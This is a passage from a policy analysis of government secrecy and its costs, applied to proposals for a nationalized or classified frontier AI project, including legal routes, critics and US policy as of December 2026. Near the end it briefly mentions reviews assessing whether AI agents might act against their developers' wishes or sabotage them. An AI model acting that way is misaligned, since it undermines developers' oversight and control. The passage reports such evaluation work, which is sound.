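In *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan explains that ordinary regulations govern how citizens behave, while secrecy governs what they may know, and citizens are not told what is being withheld. He also thought the government could protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall.

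Moynihan's best example concerns a policy decision rather than a technology. In 1960 an American researcher surveyed 1,000 Cubans and found that most strongly supported Fidel Castro. The U.S. government received the results, but the next year it backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs that depended on Cubans rising against Castro. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention to the survey if it had been secret.

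On technology, Moynihan mostly relied on a 1957 commission led by the lawyer Loyd Wright, which had warned that overclassification slows science and deprives the United States of lead time. Moynihan also thought the Soviet Union had declined partly because its leaders rarely knew what was really happening, but he gave no evidence to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the country's other problems.

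The Energy Department's panel, also in 1997, mainly concluded that decades of secrecy had made the public suspicious and the department's work harder. It wanted the department to protect less information but protect it better, and Congress to end the "born secret" rule for nuclear information.

### How far to trust the reviewers

Many of the reviewers had something to gain from openness. Twelve of the Corson panel's 19 members held university posts or had retired from them, and the panel's main advice was not to restrict most university research. Teller also had a political reason to favor openness. He wrote in 1982 that secrecy kept him and others from explaining to the public why the country should build defenses against nuclear missiles.

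But people with other interests also found too much secrecy. The Corson panel included a former director of the NSA and William Perry, who had overseen the stealth program at the Pentagon. The Pentagon's Committee on Classified Information (1956), made up of a lawyer and four retired generals and admirals, found that the department "withholds too much information and too much leaks out". It explained that junior officials could expect severe criticism for releasing something sensitive but rarely any for classifying too much.

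The officers did not claim that this slowed research. They worried more that staff had become careless because so many papers were secret, and that senior people were leaking information to help their own service. Their testimony supports the scientists on how much the government classified, but not on how classification affected the pace of technology.

Some of the reviews shared members, so their agreement may partly reflect the same people's views. John Deutch, a chemist and former head of the CIA, served on both the Corson panel and Moynihan's commission. The lawyer Richard Meserve served on the Corson panel and chaired the Energy Department's review.

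The government followed only some of the advice.

| Review | Main advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman Committee, 1945 | Release much of the basic science | President Truman approved the policy in March 1946 |
| Defense Science Board, 1970 | Cut classified technical information by perhaps 90% | The Pentagon made no cut on that scale |
| Corson panel, 1982 | Leave most university research unrestricted | President Reagan adopted a similar principle in 1985 |
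| Moynihan's commission, 1997 | Define and limit secrecy by law | Congress considered a bill but did not pass it |
| Energy Department panel, 1997 | Protect less, and end the "born secret" rule | The "born secret" rule is still law |

*Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998) describes the bipartisan bill that followed Moynihan's report. Presidents could also reverse secrecy policy without Congress. In 1982 Reagan ordered officials to treat information as classified, pending a review, whenever they had reasonable doubt about whether it needed to be.

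Some smaller reforms did work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Government Secrecy* (2009) says the Energy Department eliminated dozens of obsolete categories of secrets after a review that began in 1995. An appeals panel created in 1995 has declassified, in whole or in part, most of the documents it has examined. Its record is one of the few pieces of numerical evidence for overclassification, but people mainly appeal when they think a document should be public, so the documents it examines are not a typical sample.

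Because officials had more to fear from a leak than from slow research, their rejection of the advice does not show that it was wrong. But the Pentagon never tried a 90% cut in classification, so nobody knows whether it would have sped up American technology or mostly helped rivals.

The main official judgments about whether classification slows research still date from the Cold War, and recent assessments cover other subjects. In 2020 a federal advisory board on declassification concentrated on how agencies should handle the huge number of digital records. Hathaway (2021), a law professor at Yale, discusses how secrecy harms national security, but her work is a law review article, not an official inquiry.

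## Proposals for a nationalized or classified frontier AI project

Since 2024, people have argued about whether the US government should take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly every intellectual task, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Many invoke the Manhattan Project, but they disagree about who should own the work, who should direct it and what should be secret.

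### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a government AI project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling classified information. The government would vet them heavily, monitor them constantly and restrict their freedom to leave.

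Aschenbrenner wanted to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. He thought China could easily steal both from American companies, and that no company could withstand a full Chinese spying effort without help from US intelligence agencies.

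He expected money, pooled talent and an enormous supply of computer chips to speed up the research, and secrecy to stop China from catching up by theft. He did not claim that secrecy would make the research faster. The project could then "spend some of our lead" on safety, for example by delaying a training run when test results looked worrying. He admitted he was not confident the government would be competent at this, but he trusted competing startups less.

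Aschenbrenner expected the AI companies to merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the government rather than be taken over outright. Their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He also wanted more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, and suggested that the Senate confirm key officials. Private companies would sell civilian applications once the initial danger had passed.

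In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, in which the government would fund AI and data center companies through long-term contracts. The recommendation addressed speed and funding but did not specify what the program should keep secret.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, tried to work out how to secure such a project. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and staff at leading AI companies. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab". If this is right, American companies gain little lead time from keeping their methods unpublished, because the rival they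 most want to delay can already read them.

Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they blacked out parts of the published report, so readers can't check all of it. They cite some public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. They also say most labs had improved their security somewhat since an earlier investigation that ended in 2024.

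Harris and Harris wanted a new data center with security built in from the start, since equipment made in China could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. They also worried about staff, because many researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. A project that excluded these researchers would lose people who know how to build the technology. Harris and Harris were undecided about whether the government should nationalize the labs or hire them under contract.

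Their interviews also suggest that commercial secrecy was already keeping officials uninformed. A former researcher told them labs tried to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government, which "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs".

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asked how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She proposed that technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the scale of training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

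She also proposed a channel for urgent warnings, modeled on CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Under her proposal, staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case, and the process would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it.

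The board might matter more than the warning channel. Robert Peurifoy's warnings about American nuclear weapons reached the right officials, but he had no one to turn to who could overrule them.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants nationalization for very different reasons. In a late October column, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should seize the AI companies without paying their owners. He sees AI as a question of sovereignty, because a few company heads control a technology that could destroy jobs and, by some of their own researchers' estimates, might kill everyone. After a reader pointed out that France had paid industry huge sums for its nationalizations in the 1980s, he said he did not want to follow that model.

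Ackerman complains that people outside the labs can't tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. He also objects to the companies' growing ties with the security agencies. Both complaints are reasons to want more openness, so a supporter of his plan could easily oppose the locked-down project that Aschenbrenner predicted.

### Ownership, control, classification and security

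These proposals involve four separate decisions. Under public ownership, the state owns the company or laboratory. Under central control, one authority decides who may train the most capable models and for what purpose. Classification restricts research to people the government has cleared. Weight security uses guards, computer defenses and staff checks to stop anyone from copying a trained model.

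A government could choose any one of them without the other three, as these examples show.

| Measure | Example without the other three |
|---|---|
| Public ownership | A state university trains a model and publishes both its methods and its weights |
| Central control | An agency decides which private companies may train large models, but they publish their methods and weights |
| Classification | The Patent Office puts a secrecy order on a private inventor's application |
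| Weight security | A private company publishes its methods but guards its trained models |

Ownership, central direction and secrecy can be combined in many ways. Lockheed, a private company, built the F-117 in secret under the Air Force's direction. NASA, a public agency, ran the Apollo moon program with central direction and in full public view. The government's current tests of frontier models for hacking ability are classified, but private companies own the models and can sell them to the public.

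Securing a model's weights should slow research much less than classifying algorithmic secrets such as new training methods. The weights are a very large file on particular computers, so a company can limit who copies them while its researchers continue to talk freely. A new training method may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation, so a project that wants to protect it has to restrict what its researchers say and to whom. Strict rules of this kind would bring back the problems of compartmentalization.

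Even a company that guarded its AI model's weights perfectly could lose some of its advantage by selling access to the model, because other developers could train weaker models on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Preventing this completely would mean giving up most of the company's customers.

### Legal routes

The president can't simply classify a private company's research, because the 2009 executive order that governs ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The easiest way around this is a contract in which the company accepts security rules in return for money, as Lockheed and Northrop did for stealth aircraft. Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture could work this way.

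The government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to pressure companies that refused. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense" and control how essential materials, services and facilities are distributed. The government could claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would give it central control without owning any company. She adds that this follows from a literal reading of the act, and that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

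Ackerman hopes to use the same law for confiscation, which would be much harder. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The law is mainly meant for directing production, and a company forced to fill a government order could still publish its research unless the contract required secrecy.

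Secrecy orders are a poor fit for AI. The Patent Office can issue one only when somebody applies for a patent, and a company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never has to apply. Even if the company did apply, the order would not protect a model's weights.

The government has faced a similar problem with cryptography, which is also mostly mathematics and software. Around 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations studied public cryptography alongside invention secrecy and Restricted Data. AI companies could agree to let officials see papers before publication, as cryptographers did with the NSA. This arrangement would need no new law, but it would bind only the companies that agreed to it.

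The broadest proposal is a new category of information, modeled on Restricted Data, that would make certain AI research secret from the moment someone created it. Mark and Scher (2025), who are looking for legal ways to constrain dangerous AI, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for this in *Governing AI R&D*. For people with that aim, slower research would be a benefit of classification, whereas Aschenbrenner saw secrecy as a way to stay ahead in a race. The same law could serve either purpose, so members of Congress could support it for different reasons.

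Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that the "born secret" rules in existing nuclear secrecy law "may very well apply to AI". If they do, a model that worked out a nuclear weapon detail from public sources could produce information that is secret by law, even if nobody involved had a clearance. Federal law might also override state attempts to regulate nuclear risks from AI.

The government has occasionally used this power on private research. It classified SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. Secrecy News first reported this as the only such case, then corrected itself after an Energy Department official recalled at least one more, involving a similar laser technology. These uranium cases are a narrow precedent for classifying AI methods, many of which are also used in ordinary commercial products.

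The main constitutional objection comes from the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A rule that bans speech before it is published is a "prior restraint", the kind of speech limit American courts are least willing to accept. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic example. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. One plausible reason is that a written algorithm explains an idea, while weights are billions of numbers that people learn little from reading. If courts agreed, the government would find it easier to require security for weights than to stop researchers from sharing ideas. But Mark and Scher also consider a ban on openly releasing models a prior restraint, so the government could not count on winning that case either.

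The Progressive case of 1979 did not settle whether even nuclear information can be born secret. A born-secret rule for AI would probably be harder to defend, because a training method, unlike the design of a hydrogen bomb, has many uses and might contribute to harm only much later. The encyclopedia entry *Born secret* describes another objection, that the doctrine can make it a crime to discuss information that is already public. AI researchers have published a great deal, so a broad category of secret information could cover ideas that thousands of people already know and use.

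A president could not create such a category alone. Mark and Scher stress that an agency would need authority from Congress and would have to move fast to keep up with the technology. Nuclear officials had an easier job because they could define most of their subject by a few materials and the devices made from them.

### The critics' case

Critics of the Manhattan Project model mostly accept that AI matters for national security. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), former diplomat Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, also call for a large national program, but they would base it on Apollo. Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses, while the Manhattan Project pursued one weapon in secret. Chessen and Martell calculate that each program cost about 0.4% of US economic output a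 year, equivalent to about $100 billion today.

Chessen and Martell argue that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government. By their account, nuclear power has killed very few Americans, but people came to fear it partly because they associated it with nuclear weapons. A secret, military AI program could make people suspicious of AI in the same way, and they would then be slow to adopt it. Chessen and Martell think a country benefits from a technology mainly by using it widely, so slow adoption would weaken the United States even if it built the best model.

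They also warn that a militarized program could start a race that America might lose, because China builds power stations and other large projects quickly and AI needs enormous amounts of electricity. They expect any attempt to keep AGI knowledge secret to fail and to "stifle U.S. progress", as the underlying methods have spread around the world since 2017.

Their alternative would keep research unclassified but protect the weights of expensive models from theft, and it would fund research on safety and security. Apollo is an imperfect guide because the United States wanted the world to watch it reach the moon. A rival also could not have undone that achievement by repeating it, whereas one might erase a lead in AI by copying a model.

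Chessen and Martell disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about what kind of technology AGI would be. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, so even imperfect secrecy might be worth its drawbacks. They see AGI as a general-purpose technology that would not give any country a sudden victory. If they are right, slower adoption at home matters much more than delaying rivals by a few months.

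Other critics of his forecast point out that armed forces depend on electricity and jet engines even though those industries are not secret. Governments usually classify only the last few steps, such as the plans for a particular bomber. They could do the same with AI by classifying military applications and leaving the general models to private companies. This would work if turning a model into a weapon took a lot of extra knowledge and equipment, but it would offer little protection if a single stolen model could do most military tasks on request.

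Gibbons criticizes nuclear analogies for AI in a 2026 essay, but she thinks they rightly draw attention to the danger of giving one person so much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. She also cites experts on the analogy who point out that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful model for anyone to use. The harm from AI may come later, from what many users do with the model.

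Her point about concentrated power applies both to leaving the companies alone, which keeps the decisions with a few executives, and to a secret government project, which could hand them to a few officials whom the public can't watch. Gibbons's aim of giving the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI supports a stronger public role, but not necessarily secrecy.

### Where US policy stands in December 2026

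As of early December 2026, the US government has announced no plan to nationalize AI companies or to classify private AI research in general. It is relying mostly on purchases, partnerships and voluntary agreements, parts of which are secret. This does not rule out a government AI project that has not been acknowledged.

The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, President Trump's program of AI for science. The department is supposed to build a shared platform of supercomputers, data and AI models for problems such as fusion energy and new materials. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes. But the mission is much less closed than the Manhattan Project was. Trump's order opens it to universities and companies, and requires the department to set rules for ownership and trade secrets.

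The order requires the platform to follow "applicable classification" rules and the department to vet the platform's users, but it does not list which data, models or results will be secret. The department had until August 2026 to try to demonstrate a working version of the platform on at least one problem. It must also report to the president every year, but the order does not require it to publish the reports.

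Two documents from June 2026 deal more directly with frontier AI. The order that set up classified tests of models' hacking ability lets the NSA director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House told officials to share the test results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn everything the government knows about its own model.

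Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, disputes how voluntary this is. In September it sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the rules. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that officials are deciding which models companies may release, when and to whom, "almost entirely in secret". The scheme is voluntary on paper, but the allegation could still be partly right if companies feel unable to refuse a government that is also a customer. Outsiders can't easily check this without seeing the framework.

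The other document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers military and intelligence agencies. It directs them to buy the most advanced models from several suppliers and to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, which is quite different from running one central project. They must also make sure that no company can switch off or secretly alter a system the armed forces depend on. This gives the government more control over the models it uses without giving it ownership of the companies that make them.

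The same memorandum orders plans for high-security AI computing facilities. It also tells agencies to help "willing" companies protect their technology, including from distillation, by sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff and strengthening data centers. This resembles the security help that both Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris wanted, but without the merger. The memorandum calls for a classified annex within 90 days, by about September. The public does not know what the annex contains or whether it affects research inside the companies.

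Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, a few days after the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It is a task force that coordinates policy, and its announced duties do not include building AI.

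The group adopted its charter on October 15, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It then had 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. In November, the Justice Department launched a separate body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which aims to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according to Bonk (2026) in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*.

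The Super Intelligence Force's most important decision about secrecy may concern accidents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in the group, is building a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The force's leaders have told companies that they won't tolerate late reports. It is not publicly known whether the reports will be classified, or whether companies will be able to read about each other's failures.

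## How far the historical evidence carries over to frontier AI

A historical case of secrecy is a good guide to AI only if the causes of its outcome also exist in AI. Lyman Briggs locked Britain's uranium reports in a safe, and American physicists went without them for months. A manager at an AI lab could similarly withhold a report on a new training method. The F-117's long lead is a poorer guide because it depended largely on factories and materials that rivals could not match, whereas a trained AI model is a file that can be copied.

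### Lessons from the atomic bomb

Writers on AI policy often use nuclear weapons as a precedent. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so and collected the main differences between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Inspectors can find and count nuclear material more easily than software. Governments controlled nuclear research from early on, but private companies lead in AI. AI is also changing faster, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has yet produced wide agreement about its dangers.

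Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because we learn something by discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The comparison does seem useful for warning about what can go wrong, but it doesn't help much in predicting how long a secret would last. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb from a stolen design mainly because it needed uranium and reactors, so we can learn little about AI from that delay.

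Three of the reviewed works deal with secrecy itself. Katja Grace (2015) studied Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research out of the journals and judged its success limited or ambiguous at best.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) was more skeptical. He thinks the leading project would have very little time to stop and work on safety just before the most powerful systems arrive, which is when some people would do that work. He expects key ideas to leak about as fast as they did from the American and British bomb projects, even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind. This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's hope of using some of the American lead to work on safety. The bomb's history supports Ord on the leaks, but the United States still had a four-year lead. His conclusion is stronger for AI, because a rival that learned a new training method might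 already own the chips to use it.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) studied the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international organization. They list excessive secrecy among the reasons the plan lost support, along with growing Cold War tension and domestic politics. Although they acknowledge that this is a single case, they argue that secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. The case matters most for AI if governments want to agree on limits, since each would need a way to see what the others' laboratories were doing.

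### The project's own speed

According to Quist, the Manhattan Project succeeded under strict secrecy partly because it employed most of the leading Allied nuclear scientists. AI specialists are spread among competing companies, universities and several countries, so a classified American project would start with a smaller share of them. Unlike the scientists who lost access to German journals in the First World War, its staff could still read open research, but they could no longer discuss puzzling results with outsiders or ask them to check claims.

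A merged project would also let researchers from the leading AI companies, which already hide their methods from each other, talk freely in one place, as the scattered bomb physicists did once they reached Los Alamos. This benefit comes from central control, not classification, but it could offset some of the delay from classification.

Staffing a classified AI project would be harder than staffing one in the 1940s. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come originally from China. Government background checks can take months or years, and investigators might never complete them for many of these people. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreigners, including Fermi, Szilard and Bethe, but most of them had fled the governments they were working against. A Chinese researcher may have relatives whom the Chinese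 government can threaten. Researchers today also have other job offers. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota.

Protecting only the model weights would affect fewer people. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on the subject, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories needs no direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Only small groups would have to work in strict isolation.

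A classified project might also lose its commercial users. Lockheed needed only one customer for the F-117, but AI companies earn money from the public, and their users find faults and applications that test teams would miss. The government could replace the money more easily than the users. GCHQ thought of public-key cryptography years before anyone outside but did little with it, whereas outsiders quickly found new uses once they discovered it.

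AI models now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, a source of speed that the wartime projects lacked. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from using AI in the research.

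A secret project could run as many copies of its models as its computers allowed, without recruiting or vetting anyone. Problems with hiring and morale might therefore matter less than they did at Los Alamos. Compartmentalization could still slow the work, since an AI agent that lacks a relevant result will waste time rediscovering it, as a person would. But as AI does more of the research, evidence from laboratories staffed by people becomes a weaker guide to how much secrecy would slow progress.

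### Later work at home

Gross found that long secrecy orders on outside inventors' patents made those patents less likely to lead to later inventions. The same could happen in AI, where a single method can be useful in fields its inventors know nothing about. The harm might also come sooner. Some wartime orders lasted about five years, but AI companies release new models several times a year, so if a method stayed secret for only one year, other developers could build several generations of models without it.

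The patent studies compared secret inventions with public ones, but many of the best AI methods are already trade secrets, so classifying them would add less harm than the studies suggest. Classification would do more harm if it also covered universities and open-source developers, who still publish much of their work.

Developers can also help later work by selling a product without explaining how they made it. Engineering Research Associates did this when it sold the computer it had built for Navy codebreakers. An AI project that classified its training methods but still sold access to its models would likewise give the rest of the economy some of the benefit.

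### Why better methods make secrecy both more valuable and more costly

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

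If methods matter this much, a rival that learns them can get far more out of the chips it already has. Restrictions on selling chips to China would then do less to preserve the American lead, and protecting algorithmic secrets would matter more. But other American developers would gain from the same methods, so secrecy would also hold those developers back more.

Suppose two American companies each discover a method that doubles what a developer can get from the same chips, and the two methods can be combined. If both companies keep their methods secret, each has a twofold gain and a Chinese rival has none. If both publish, all three have a fourfold gain. Publishing therefore gives each American company one extra doubling and the rival two.

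This example also shows the best argument for a merged, classified project. Both American teams would get the fourfold gain, and the rival would get nothing while the secret lasted. But the project would shut out everyone else in the country who might have used those two methods to find a third.

### How rivals catch up

A theft of model weights would probably do more damage than the historical cases suggest. Germany captured a British magnetron in February 1943 and needed about a year and a half to start delivering its own microwave radar. A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, but a thief with unrestricted access could copy them easily and would then have a finished product. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would not automatically learn how to train a better one, so the original developer could pull ahead again with its next model.

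Training methods also spread when people change jobs. Klaus Fuchs had to pass on the bomb's design in secret, whereas AI researchers can legally move to a competitor, and they remember how their old employer's models work. Classification would probably be a stronger deterrent to sharing that knowledge than a company's threat to sue, but it couldn't protect methods that former employees have already taken elsewhere.

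Independent discovery is probably faster in AI than it was in cryptography. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years, partly because few academics then worked on ciphers. AI is more like nuclear fission research in 1939, when several strong groups were working on the same questions and got similar answers within weeks. Releasing a model also shows everyone that its new abilities are possible, as the first hydrogen bomb test did for that weapon in 1952. Most algorithmic secrets would therefore probably last months rather than years. A method might stay secret longer if finding it took experiments that few others could afford.

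Distillation lets a rival pick up some of a model's abilities from its answers, without stealing anything from the laboratory. On September 8, 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by using gray-market go-between services, and saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and wrote that it made their development times "significantly shorter".

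China rejected the accusations the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

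The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale and to how the companies obtained access. The commerce ministry defends the technique, but that does not rebut the charge that these companies broke the American companies' terms of use.

The advisory also describes DeepSeek as drawing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. The accusation may still be right in general, but the advisory puts no figure on "significantly shorter", so we can't use it to estimate how many months distillation has reduced the American lead by.

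In the earlier cases, no rival copied a weapon's abilities this way. German receivers could detect a bomber from its radar signals, but German engineers did not learn from those signals how to build a magnetron. Classifying a model's training methods would not stop distillation, because the rival needs only the model's answers.

The agencies advise companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with each other and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. These measures may slow distillation, but Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders can't extract sensitive information from it.

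Secrecy can also make a rival hurry. American scientists raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, although the German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war. In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but by 1961 it could find only four. The United States sped up both times, partly because it could not see how little its rival was doing. A secret American AI project might have the same effect on China. Public releases currently give each country some idea of where the other stands, though companies also have unreleased models.

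### What AI companies reveal about safety

AI provides some evidence about secrecy and safety knowledge, although it comes from commercial secrecy, not classification. For its November 2026 assessment, METR interviewed Anthropic staff and saw the company's forecasts, its data on training and computing power, and the test scores of unreleased models. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

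METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the acceleration could continue. METR's estimate was also very uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report.

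In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

This kind of safety information is harder to share than the warning Richard Feynman took to Oak Ridge. He could explain how to store uranium safely without describing the bomb, but evidence about what is speeding up AI research may show a competitor how to speed up its own. Anthropic therefore has a plausible non-commercial reason for the redactions, although it also benefits commercially from them.

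METR's access was still useful. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

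In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The public could not have learned this from Anthropic's report alone.

In May, METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's case relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Quist expected this kind of error to persist when too few qualified people can read a secret report.

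Companies seem to share more when the subject is a model's behavior. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions that METR noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

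Competitors have also shared safety tests directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's public models and published the results. Neither company had to disclose its model weights or training methods. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models made few factual errors in one test but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

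In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how well the company's successive models predict text after their first stage of training. He suggested that companies use such measures to set common limits, and cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan then published the same kind of data for Anthropic. The figures show how much the models have improved without revealing how the companies did it. But they leave out the second stage of training, which teaches models to do things like write code.

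These cases show that developers can often share safety tests without revealing the methods behind their models. Ding's study of nuclear weapon locks suggests that safety measures that engineers build deep into a system will be harder to share this way. There are only a few of the AI cases, and the companies agreed to all of them, so they don't show that a company would volunteer a very damaging result.

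### Comparing three designs

A government could classify an entire frontier AI project. It could instead protect the weights, leave safety research open, and let companies decide which of their other methods to publish. Or it could classify the work but give clearances to outside reviewers. The table gives the likely effects of each option, based on the historical cases and the evidence from AI.

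| Design | Own speed | Later work at home | Delay to rivals | Safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything classified | Slower, by an unknown amount | Most harm | Longest, if the project stops selling its models | Depends on insiders |
| Open safety research, protected weights | Little change | Least harm | Limits theft of models, but not the spread of methods | Most outside checking |
| Classified work, cleared outside reviewers | Slower, but reviewers may catch mistakes | Most harm | Nearly as long as with everything classified | Some outside checking, which the public can't verify |

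The case for classifying everything depends on how much it would lengthen the American lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that under current rules the United States would reach some new level of AI in 24 months and China in 30. Full classification slows the American project by 3 months. It slows China by 5, because Chinese companies learn fewer American methods and can no longer distill the project's models, which are no longer on sale. Then

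*change in lead* = 5 − 3 = 2 months,

and the lead grows from six months to eight. If the project keeps selling its models, and distillation saves China 3 of those 5 months, the change is 2 − 3 = −1 month and the lead shrinks to five. With these numbers, classification lengthens the lead only if Americans also give up buying the best American models.

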